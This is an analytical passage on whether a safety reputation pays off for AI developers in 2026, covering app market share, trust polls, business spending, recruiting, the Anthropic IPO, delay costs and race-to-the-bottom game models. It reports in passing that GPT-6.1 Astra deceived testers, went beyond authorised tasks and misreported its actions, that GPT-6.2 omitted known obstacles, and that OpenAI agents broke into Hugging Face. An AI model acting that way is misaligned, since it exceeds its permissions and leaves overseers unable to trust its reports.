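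Sources disagree about when Claude overtook ChatGPT. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that Claude led in US downloads on Saturday. But Apple's chart leaves out Android phones, and *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Claude was only fifth in Google's app store on Monday. Data from the app-data firm Apptopia showed ChatGPT ahead in total US downloads on both days of the weekend, and Lee's figures showed Claude ahead for the first time on Monday 2 March.

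Claude was already rising in the App Store before the dispute came to a head. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that it ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts, which mocked OpenAI for putting advertising in ChatGPT, and stayed in the top 10 afterwards. This doesn't quite match Lee's figures, which have Claude more than 20 places below the top on 22 February, but both accounts show an earlier rise. Apptopia's March brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), attributes Claude's success largely to a better product and app-install campaigns. Claude's share of US daily chatbot users rose from about 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February, and almost all of that growth came before the dispute became a national story.

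### What was left by September

Apptopia's explanation fits February well but March less well, when Claude gained about six percentage points of market share. US downloads rose from 670,000 in January to 7.42 million in March, then fell to 3.26 million in September, according to Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*. September's figure was 56% below the peak but nearly five times January's.

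| Month in 2026 | Claude's share of US daily chatbot app users | ChatGPT's share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% | Apptopia |
| February | Nearly 4% | 42% | Apptopia |
| March | About 10% | Below 40% | Tech Newsday |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% | Apptopia |
| September | 14.9% | 30.7% | Big Technology |

The March figures come from Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT loses ground as rivals gain share in U.S. chatbot market* (2026). The September row is not fully comparable with the others. Big Technology puts ChatGPT's January share at 41.8%, probably because Apptopia has since added more apps to its count. Part of ChatGPT's apparent fall is therefore probably due to the change in method.

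ChatGPT was also losing market share long before the boycott. Fortune (2026) reported the decline on 5 February, and Apptopia's figures show that ChatGPT's share of US daily users fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February, with most of the loss going to Gemini.

*Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it six months after joining, up from 25% before. The newer figure may well include some people who joined in March, since they would have reached six months in September. Rijo also reports that hardly any visits to the website came from paid advertising links, which suggests that advertising was less important there than Apptopia thought it was for the app. But someone who saw a television advert and typed in Claude's address would count as an unpaid visitor.

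Most people who took up Claude kept using ChatGPT. In May, 65.8% of Claude's mobile users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January, and Apptopia concluded in its June brief that Claude was not taking consumers from ChatGPT on mobile. But people who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next month, according to Big Technology. Claude's growth mostly enlarged the market. Its monthly downloads rose by 6.75 million between January and March, while those of all chatbot apps rose by 6.46 million, so the other apps' combined monthly downloads fell by only about 290,000.

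Claude's sales on phones grew too. AppMagic, another app-data firm, estimates that consumers spent $97.2 million in Claude's mobile app in July, up from $7.5 million in January, according to 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026). ChatGPT's app took in $312.2 million. Three months at July's rate would bring Anthropic about $292 million, or 1.7% of its third-quarter revenue. The estimate excludes subscriptions bought on the website, so Anthropic's consumer business is larger than this. But even a lasting change in which apps people have on their phones adds little to the company's total sales.

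The growth has since stalled. In August, Claude's daily mobile users in the US were 12.4% below their June peak, according to Apptopia's September brief. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger* (2026) reports that Claude's subscriber growth slowed and cancellations rose in July and August, and that ChatGPT has about three times as many paying US consumers as Claude.

### Approving of a stand and trusting a product

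The people who deleted ChatGPT that weekend were protesting a military contract. Axios reported that some also cited a $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump. Someone can admire Anthropic's refusal, or dislike Trump, without having an opinion on whether Claude is well tested. The weekend is therefore good evidence that a public stand on values can attract consumers, but weak evidence that careful testing can.

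The hacking incidents that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed on 30 July and 4 August seem to have had little effect on consumers' use of Claude. They should have put some people off if consumers had chosen Claude because they believed it was safe. Claude's daily users did fall by 7% in August, while the chatbot apps that Apptopia follows, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, lost 3.4% combined. But judging by the June peak, Claude had already lost about 6% in July, before almost any of the news, and its downloads held steady in September. Either few consumers heard about the incidents or few of them cared. The false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, which ordinary people would have found much easier to follow, became public only in October.

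### What the public thinks of each company

Most Americans know too little about Anthropic to trust or distrust it. Just before the dispute, 6% of US adults had used Claude and 44% had used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). By June 51% had heard of Claude, according to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), but people can recognise a product's name without knowing much about its maker. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), most respondents could not tell the AI companies apart well enough to say much about them.

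The polling company Morning Consult asks people whether they trust a brand "to do the right thing". The table uses its March and April results from *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026). Net trust is the percentage who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it, and the fifth column excludes people with no opinion.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among those with an opinion | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
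|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% | +6.0 points |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% | +1.4 points |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% | −2.2 points |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% | −5.0 points |
| xAI | About 9% | 11% | 80% | 45% | −5.5 points |

Anthropic is more trusted than OpenAI among people with an opinion, but less trusted than Google, which most people know for its search engine. Anthropic's net trust rose by only 1.4 points in a year that included the publicity from its dispute in February and March. Google's rose four times as much without a comparable dispute.

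Anthropic looks much stronger in the annual reputation ranking by Axios and The Harris Poll. Axios (2026) reported that it came 15th among the 100 companies most visible to Americans, while OpenAI came 68th. Republicans' and Democrats' ratings differed by one point for Anthropic and 12 points for OpenAI. According to The Harris Poll (2026), only people who said they were familiar with a company could rate it, and about 325 people rated each one. Those who could rate Anthropic were a small and probably well-informed part of the public. The interviews ran from 13 February to 3 March, mostly before the weekend of the boycott, so the ranking can't show how much the refusal helped.

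In a May survey of 1,566 registered voters, 59% chose none of eight large technology companies or were unsure when asked which they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, according to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). Google led with 10%, so Anthropic had no more than that. Amodei's net rating was minus 33, better than Altman's minus 51 and Zuckerberg's minus 66. Veleonis advises companies on public opinion, so it benefits if they worry about their image.

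Amodei's advantage disappears among younger people. In an August poll for CNBC, more than three quarters of Americans aged 18 to 34 distrusted him to act responsibly with AI, while about 70% distrusted Altman and Zuckerberg (The News International, *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds*, 2026). Amodei called public hostility to AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and doubted that any publicity campaign could fix it (Common Dreams, *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers*, 2026).

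The subjects that earned Anthropic its reputation among specialists matter less to the wider public. In Morning Consult's May survey, 39% agreed that AI companies' products had spread misinformation and 38% that they threatened jobs, but only 20% saw a real risk that they would end human civilisation. Axios noted that AI executives' predictions of lost jobs are adding to people's fears. A chief executive who warns openly about job losses may seem responsible to AI researchers but threatening to people who fear losing their jobs.

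### Three shocks and what businesses spent

Anthropic earns far more of its revenue from businesses, and three events in 2026 should have changed their spending if safety were a main reason they chose a supplier. The table lists each event with spending figures from earlier sections.

| Shock | What happened to spending | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute with the Pentagon, February | Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second | Strong demand for its coding tools, but also outages and usage limits |
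| Shutdown of Fable 5, June | Revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, but Anthropic lost share to OpenAI on OpenRouter over the first nine months | GPT-5.6, OpenAI's price cuts, new data rules for Fable 5, more computing capacity |
| Incident reports, 30 July to 9 October | Its share of token spending at Ramp's customers rose from 51.3% to 60.5% between late September and late October | Three new Claude models and large price cuts by both companies |

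After the February dispute, business spending shifted towards Anthropic. The company had $4.8 billion of revenue in the first quarter and expected $10.9 billion in the second, according to Martin Cid Magazine, and actual second-quarter revenue was higher. But much of that growth came from programming tools. First-time buyers among Ramp's customers had moved sharply towards Anthropic between early December and March, so the shift may well have begun before the dispute. A chip shortage also limited how much any new goodwill could add to sales.

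The dispute also led some contractors to drop Claude. A law firm that admired the refusal might have signed up in the same week that an engineering company with Navy contracts left, and total revenue would show only the net effect.

The June shutdown tested customers' trust in Anthropic as a reliable supplier as much as their trust in the safety of its models. The government had acted because of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, which was bad publicity for a company known for caution. Anthropic then lost ground to OpenAI over the summer on OpenRouter, where customers can switch models most easily. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and cut its prices in the same weeks, and the business owners who told The Wall Street Journal why they switched cited cost.

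The incident reports are the best of the three tests because weekly figures cover the periods before and after the last one, Anthropic's report of 9 October. Two weeks after that report, Anthropic's share of token spending was about nine percentage points higher than in late September, and in mid-November it still had most of that gain. Businesses evidently did not desert Anthropic, but the newer and cheaper models it released in late September are an obvious reason for the gain, and OpenAI's price cuts reduced the value of OpenAI's sales. OpenAI's agent had also broken into Hugging Face in July, so a buyer worried about such incidents had little reason to prefer OpenAI.

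New models make all these comparisons harder because they enlarge the whole market. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that each major launch it tracked coincided with growth in total use, and that Claude gained users even when OpenAI released a model. Anthropic's revenue could therefore rise after a damaging incident just because more companies were buying AI.

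The figures rule out a mass departure but could easily miss a modest effect. When prices and new models move market share nine points in a month, nobody could spot a loss of one or two points caused by reputation. Even a small loss could matter, since 2% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $340 million, more than any Pentagon contract it has held. Records of lost sales would be more useful than market shares. If hospitals and banks delayed more purchases than software companies in the weeks after 9 October, that would suggest that safety news matters to cautious buyers.

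### Recruiting and keeping staff

Job candidates can learn more about a developer's safety work than customers can, because they often know people who work there. They may also care more about it, since some would be building the systems they fear.

Retention figures from 2025 favour Anthropic, but only slightly over Google DeepMind. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the opposite direction.

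Safety may be one reason people joined Anthropic and stayed, but the company was also growing fast and its shares were becoming much more valuable, which gave them another strong reason. DeepMind kept nearly as many people without making safety so central to its image. The retention figures cover people hired by 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller than it is now.

Individual cases show more clearly that safety affects where some researchers choose to work. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI, joined Anthropic early in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

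Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 and left the AI industry. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, had resigned in February, writing in a letter that "the world is in peril".

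The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10% and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he considered the risk from current models low. Most employers would not want a senior employee to say this weeks before a share sale, but Anthropic still employed him. That may reassure researchers who want to speak freely, though the episode probably alarmed some investors.

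A reputation for safety can help a developer hire people who will later hold it to a demanding standard. State of AI similarly argues that a company which deliberately recruits people who take extinction seriously will sometimes see them act on that concern. Some will leave publicly and damage the reputation that attracted them. xAI, which has little reputation for safety to lose, has also had trouble keeping people. Eight of its co-founders had left by mid-May, though not necessarily over safety.

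### How investors priced it

The Pentagon's designation and Anthropic's gloomy view of AI did not stop investors from buying its shares in November. Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains* reports that investors asked for seven times as many shares as were on sale, and that more than half of the institutions that bid got none. State of AI had predicted in September that Anthropic's frankness about extinction would start to cost it money once it had to put its risks in a legal document. The prospectus did list human extinction among the risks, and the sale still set a record. Buyers might have paid even more without those warnings, but there is no way to know.

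Emil Michael repeated the Pentagon's view of Anthropic on CNBC the morning after the listing. Anthropic's shares fell about 10% that day, to $87.28, while Nvidia fell about 6% and AMD more than 8%, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). SpaceX, another recent listing, fell more than 6%, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check*. Anthropic therefore fell only about two to four percentage points more than these companies, a difference of roughly $25 billion to $55 billion in market value.

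Even that difference probably has other causes. Morgan Stanley had just ended the trading position it used to steady the price, and newly listed shares often swing widely. Michael also told investors nothing important that was new, since the appeals court had ruled in September and Anthropic had described the dispute in its prospectus. The analysts quoted that day talked about high valuations, heavy spending and the general fall in AI shares.

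The share price also moved too much over the following days to show what value, if any, investors put on Anthropic's safety record. On 24 November the shares fell below the $83 offer price while other AI stocks were rising. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* named insider selling, cheap open-weight models and a possible slowdown in data-centre construction as the main risks. By 4 December the shares were 45% above the offer price, and opinions about Anthropic's safety record can hardly have changed that much in ten days.

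Analysts treat Anthropic's safety reputation as something it could lose. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst called incidents with rogue models a real investment risk that could lead to lawsuits, stricter regulation, slower adoption or lost trust among businesses. The analyst wanted a fuller account of this risk from Anthropic than from its rivals because the company has built its brand on caution. A strong reputation could therefore cost investors more when something goes wrong, though a weak one wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits either.

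### Growing with a weaker reputation

Several developers have gained users despite a poor reputation. Meta was among the companies that Harris's respondents liked less (Sherwood News, 2026), yet its AI app's share of US daily chatbot users rose from 15% in June to 18% in July, according to Apptopia's August brief. In August it passed Gemini to become the second-largest chatbot app in the US. Meta can promote it to the billions of people who already use its other products, but the app's users spend only about 9.5 minutes a day in it, compared with 22 in ChatGPT, and 53% of them stop using it.

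Grok's share of US daily users reached its highest level, 15.2%, in January 2026, the month of the scandal over its sexualised images of real people, according to Apptopia's February brief. By June its share had fallen to 8.7%, and its daily users had dropped 28.2% since April, according to Blacker (2026). The scandal may have done some delayed damage, but a growing percentage of Grok's users were also trying Claude and ChatGPT, so competition is a simpler explanation. Grok's downloads rose 16.6% in August, when xAI released a new model.

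A trusted name doesn't guarantee success either. Microsoft's Copilot had the second-highest net trust in Morning Consult's survey, after Gemini, but its consumer app lost 84% of its US daily users between March and July. Microsoft then merged the app into its business product. OpenAI, which ranked 68th in the Harris poll, has more than a billion monthly users on mobile. Product quality and the ability to reach people seem to matter much more to consumers than a company's reputation.

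### Which effects have the best support

The evidence is strongest for the consumer switch in February and March, because behaviour changed within hours of the news and several data firms recorded it. The switch demonstrates the appeal of a political stand, but the data can't show how much of Claude's lasting growth came from that stand rather than from advertising and better products. There is also direct evidence that a safety reputation attracts some researchers, since Coxon gave it as his reason for joining. It is plausible but unproven that such a reputation improves recruitment and retention across a whole company.

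Cautious businesses may well prefer a developer known for safety, and a preference worth a few hundred million dollars a quarter would not show up in the spending figures. For now, the evidence for this preference is mainly Anthropic's own statements. Amodei's list of business lost to the company's safety decisions also relies on its word, and Anthropic is better placed than anyone else to say how many customers it has gained because of those decisions.

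## What safety measures cost and how competition changes them

Amodei's list of lost business is hard to check, but the measures on it are public, and outsiders can estimate some of their costs. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited who could use one model, made another refuse more requests, stored customers' data for longer and cancelled a launch. The cost of each measure depended heavily on what competitors were selling at the time.

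### Holding back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was too powerful for general sale. The model had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* Anthropic gave access to defenders such as Apple, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and its rival Google so they could repair their software first. It paid for the first $100 million of use and planned to charge five times the price of Opus afterwards. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* notes that no developer had withheld a finished model from the public in this way since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019.

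Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting four months for a general release (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

Anthropic's annualised revenue was $30 billion in early April, or about $580 million a week. If a general release on 7 April would have raised sales by 10%, Anthropic lost roughly $520 million in sales over the nine weeks until Fable 5 went on sale. The real loss was probably much smaller, because Anthropic was so short of chips that spring that it was limiting existing customers' use, and a large new model would have taken chips from them. Holding back the release would have cost more if Anthropic had had spare chips.

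The delay gave defenders about six months to repair software flaws before Anthropic said, in October, that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting them. Most people who benefited from the repairs were not Anthropic's customers, so the company could not charge them.

### Filters and stored data on Fable 5

Fable 5, the version that went on general sale in June, had two safety measures that customers noticed. One was a set of strict filters that block dangerous requests. Such filters mostly inconvenience honest people, because nearly all users are honest. Suppose a model receives a million requests, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that catches 99 of those and wrongly blocks one in every 200 harmless requests will stop about 5,000 harmless requests, which is about 98% of everything it blocks.

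If the developer loosens the filter, more attacks will get through. A strict filter mostly protects strangers, but it blocks paying customers, who can try a competitor. The best argument for accepting the lost sales is Amodei's statement that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

The other measure was Anthropic's rule that it would keep users' data for 30 days. This made the model safer against misuse because stored conversations let investigators connect requests that look harmless one at a time, for example when an attacker asks for each part of a hacking tool on a different day. A developer that deletes everything immediately can't do this. But the rule put off customers such as Retool that had promised deletion to their own users, and it made the model less attractive to anyone worried about privacy.

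Anthropic discusses the data retention problem in its prospectus. thezvi listed it among the causes of a weak third quarter, along with several unpopular Opus models and a strong new model from OpenAI. Quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45% on preliminary figures, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Nobody has separated the effect of the retention rule from the other causes. Anthropic has since given some customers control of the stored data, which probably wins back some sales and makes misuse by those customers harder to investigate. Commercial pressure seems to have weakened the rule within a few months.

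### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety.

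OpenAI's delayed model had become more persistent in completing tasks, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Customers want an agent that keeps going when something fails, but the same persistence makes it more likely to work around a restriction.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the previous week, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. By cancelling the new model, it therefore lost only that model's advantage over one that was a few weeks old. But Anthropic had also just released Opus 5.5, and the missing model may be one reason, besides the poor reception of GPT-6.2, that OpenAI's revenue then stalled.

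OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite finding that it leaves out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra, so the standard that GPT-6.1 failed did not rule out every fault of the same kind. Outsiders can't tell whether the company judged this fault mild enough to accept or whether two months without a new flagship made it more willing to accept it.

Poor safety had already delayed OpenAI's work as well. A developer that saves a few weeks on testing can lose them after an incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on models meant for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said of the new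 requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

### What a week of delay costs

Anthropic's preliminary revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. More than 80% of that came from models less than six months old, which is at least $13.4 billion, or about $1 billion a week.

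If a release were delayed, most customers would keep using the previous model, so the developer would lose only the part of that money that customers would not have spent on the older model. The table assumes this part is either 10% or 30%.

| Length of delay | Sales of newer models in that time | Lost if 10% depends on the new model | Lost if 30% does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | $1.0 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
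| Six weeks | $6.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 90 days | $13.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $4.0 billion |

A six-week delay would therefore cost between 4% and 11% of one quarter's revenue. The lower figure seems more realistic for a single model, because Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic, and part of that would have gone to other Claude models anyway. The higher figure fits a delay to the whole range of models, or a delay during which a rival releases a clearly better one.

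Nearly all the lost revenue would also be lost profit, since Anthropic has to pay for most of its chips whether it uses them or not. The estimate leaves out customers who move to a competitor and stay there. Many businesses already pay two suppliers, so they can move and come back with little effort.

A delay's effect on a developer's lead may matter more than the lost sales. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, so six weeks is about a third of that gap.

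### Why competition punishes care

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build a powerful AI system. Each team chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's level of care.

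The result depends on how far ahead the leader is and how much the teams dislike losing to each other. The paper calls this dislike enmity and measures it from 0 to 1. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to build the system safely as to do so itself, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can take a level of care equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

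For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses care of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5, its rival could overtake it by choosing just under 0.3. The rival would then have almost a 30% chance of a safe win, worth almost 0.3 to it. Staying behind would be worth only 0.25, because the leader would have a 50% chance of succeeding safely and the rival values that outcome half as much as its own safe win. The leader therefore has to cut its care to 0.4 to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it could be completely careful.

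A simpler two-firm version shows what could change this. Each firm is either careful or careless, and the numbers are each firm's profit.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Firm A is careless | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being careless and 3 by being careful. If B is careless, A gets 2 by being careless and 1 by being careful. A therefore gets one unit more by being careless in both cases. The same is true for B, so both end up with 2, although both would have got 3 if both had been careful.

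Suppose customers, staff or governments reward a careful firm with something worth 1.5. Against a careful rival, A then gets 4.5 by being careful and 4 by being careless. Against a careless rival, it gets 2.5 and 2. Any reward above 1 makes care the better choice whatever the other firm does, and so does a fine of more than 1 for careless firms.

A careful firm may receive the 1.5 reward only if its rival is careless, because when both firms are careful, neither is known as the careful one. If so, a firm earns more by being careless when its rival is careful (4 rather than 3), and more by being careful when its rival is careless (2.5 rather than 2). The market settles with one careful firm and one careless firm, and the careless one earns more. For both to become careful, the careless firm has to lose something too, such as staff who leave for its rival.

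If a reputation for safety raised Anthropic's sales by 2%, or about $340 million a quarter, the added sales would cover the lower estimate of the cost of a six-week delay in about two quarters and the higher estimate in five or six. The 2026 spending figures are too noisy to show whether the reputation adds even that much.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders believed that competition could spread care instead of eroding it, an idea Amodei calls the "race to the top". In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he explains that other developers adopt good practices when those practices attract the best people. Thousands of candidates have joined Anthropic, many because of a responsible practice. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then take more interest in the practice.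 A careless company therefore loses people it wanted to hire, which is the penalty that the two-firm model needs.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks this drawback is too great because Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate", so competitors who copied them would not be safe either. He also doubts that recruits are a reliable source, because someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices, and rivals may get a false impression of how much candidates care about safety.

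Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei may be sincere but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed slowing it down. In the two-firm table, the leader gains the most if both firms agree to be careful at once, because its lead is then easier to keep. That gives Amodei a commercial reason for the proposal, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong.

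### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition has changed what developers promise in their safety frameworks. Three have written that they may do less if others do less.

| Framework | When the developer may do less | What it promised in that case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | To confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, check that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep safeguards at a more protective level |
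| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | No specific steps |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | Another developer reaches a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |

OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest and rests on the argument that some protections do society little good unless every developer adopts them. For example, securing a model's weights does little good if a rival leaves equally dangerous weights unprotected. In August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework with stricter safeguards, so it may drop its clause.

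Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, promised that the company would pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The February 2026 version dropped that promise. A pause now requires both that Anthropic leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is material, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Independent evaluators said a pause would be much harder to trigger under these conditions. The new policy also introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

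Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with *Time*, arguing that a company that stops alone leaves the frontier to less careful competitors. The argument has some force, since in the race model a leader that slows down too much loses to a team that takes more risk. But the condition about leadership is awkward because several developers are usually close together. Each can believe that it isn't clearly ahead, and then none of them has to stop.

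Firms can also cooperate, and both reach the outcome worth 3, if each promises to be careful as long as the other is. This requires each firm to see what the other does, but developers can see little of each other's testing. A firm that wrongly suspects its rival may loosen its own safeguards, and the rival may then do the same.

In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic were both more cautious than their written promises required. OpenAI cancelled a launch, and Anthropic delayed training its next model, though its own policy may not have required the delay. Both acted after the Hugging Face incident and close attention from Congress and the White House, so their caution may not last once that attention fades.

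### Practices that have spread

Some practices have spread from one developer to others. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in February 2025. Developers adopted the format more reliably than the content, as xAI's failing grade from the Future of Life Institute shows.

Embedded evaluators, like the METR researchers at Anthropic, are a more recent example. After Anthropic committed to them in September, Altman said OpenAI would admit them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The White House accord later that month added an outside auditor for all its signatories. According to thezvi, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given evaluators quite the access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

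OpenAI acted before Anthropic on some safety measures. It slowed its training in August, a month before Amodei's first essay on pacing and three months before Anthropic announced a delay. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations in October, and by November OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Both changes followed incidents in which models reached real systems, so each company may have learned more from its own mistakes than from its rival's example.

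Google and Meta did not slow down as OpenAI and Anthropic did. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta's acceleration, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google overtook Anthropic on OpenRouter at the end of November, but Anthropic's delay can't explain this because it affected a model the company had not yet begun to train.

### Calls for rules that bind everyone

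If safety measures cost a company sales only because its competitors don't take the same care, a rule that applies to every developer removes much of that cost. When all developers have to wait, customers have no newer model to switch to, so the lost share in the delay estimate falls towards the lower figure or below it.

Amodei has moved towards this position in steps. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* portrayed lawmakers as slow to act. He asked for mandatory testing of the most dangerous abilities and for government power to block releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market, using a power it said it already had.

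In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that capabilities were growing faster than safety work because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
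2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei said that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even for a good reason, because customers lose the benefit of competition.

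Altman and Musk both supported the proposal. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Such a pause would protect customers from a dangerous model, but the developer could still use it to build a stronger one.

In October, Anthropic told investors much the same thing Amodei had written in September. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company would admit evaluators on its own but would slow frontier development only together with the rest of the industry. He also noted that Anthropic's core plan relies on AI speeding up its own development, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if this fails. That plan is compatible with Amodei's position only if humans stay involved in the process, because he has called fully automated self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised".

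On 30 November Anthropic went somewhat further. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, together roughly 3% of its workforce. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei asked Congress to require every company near the frontier to wait 60 to 90 days.

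Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raised the serious objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. Meanwhile, two frontier models had gone on sale on schedule. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

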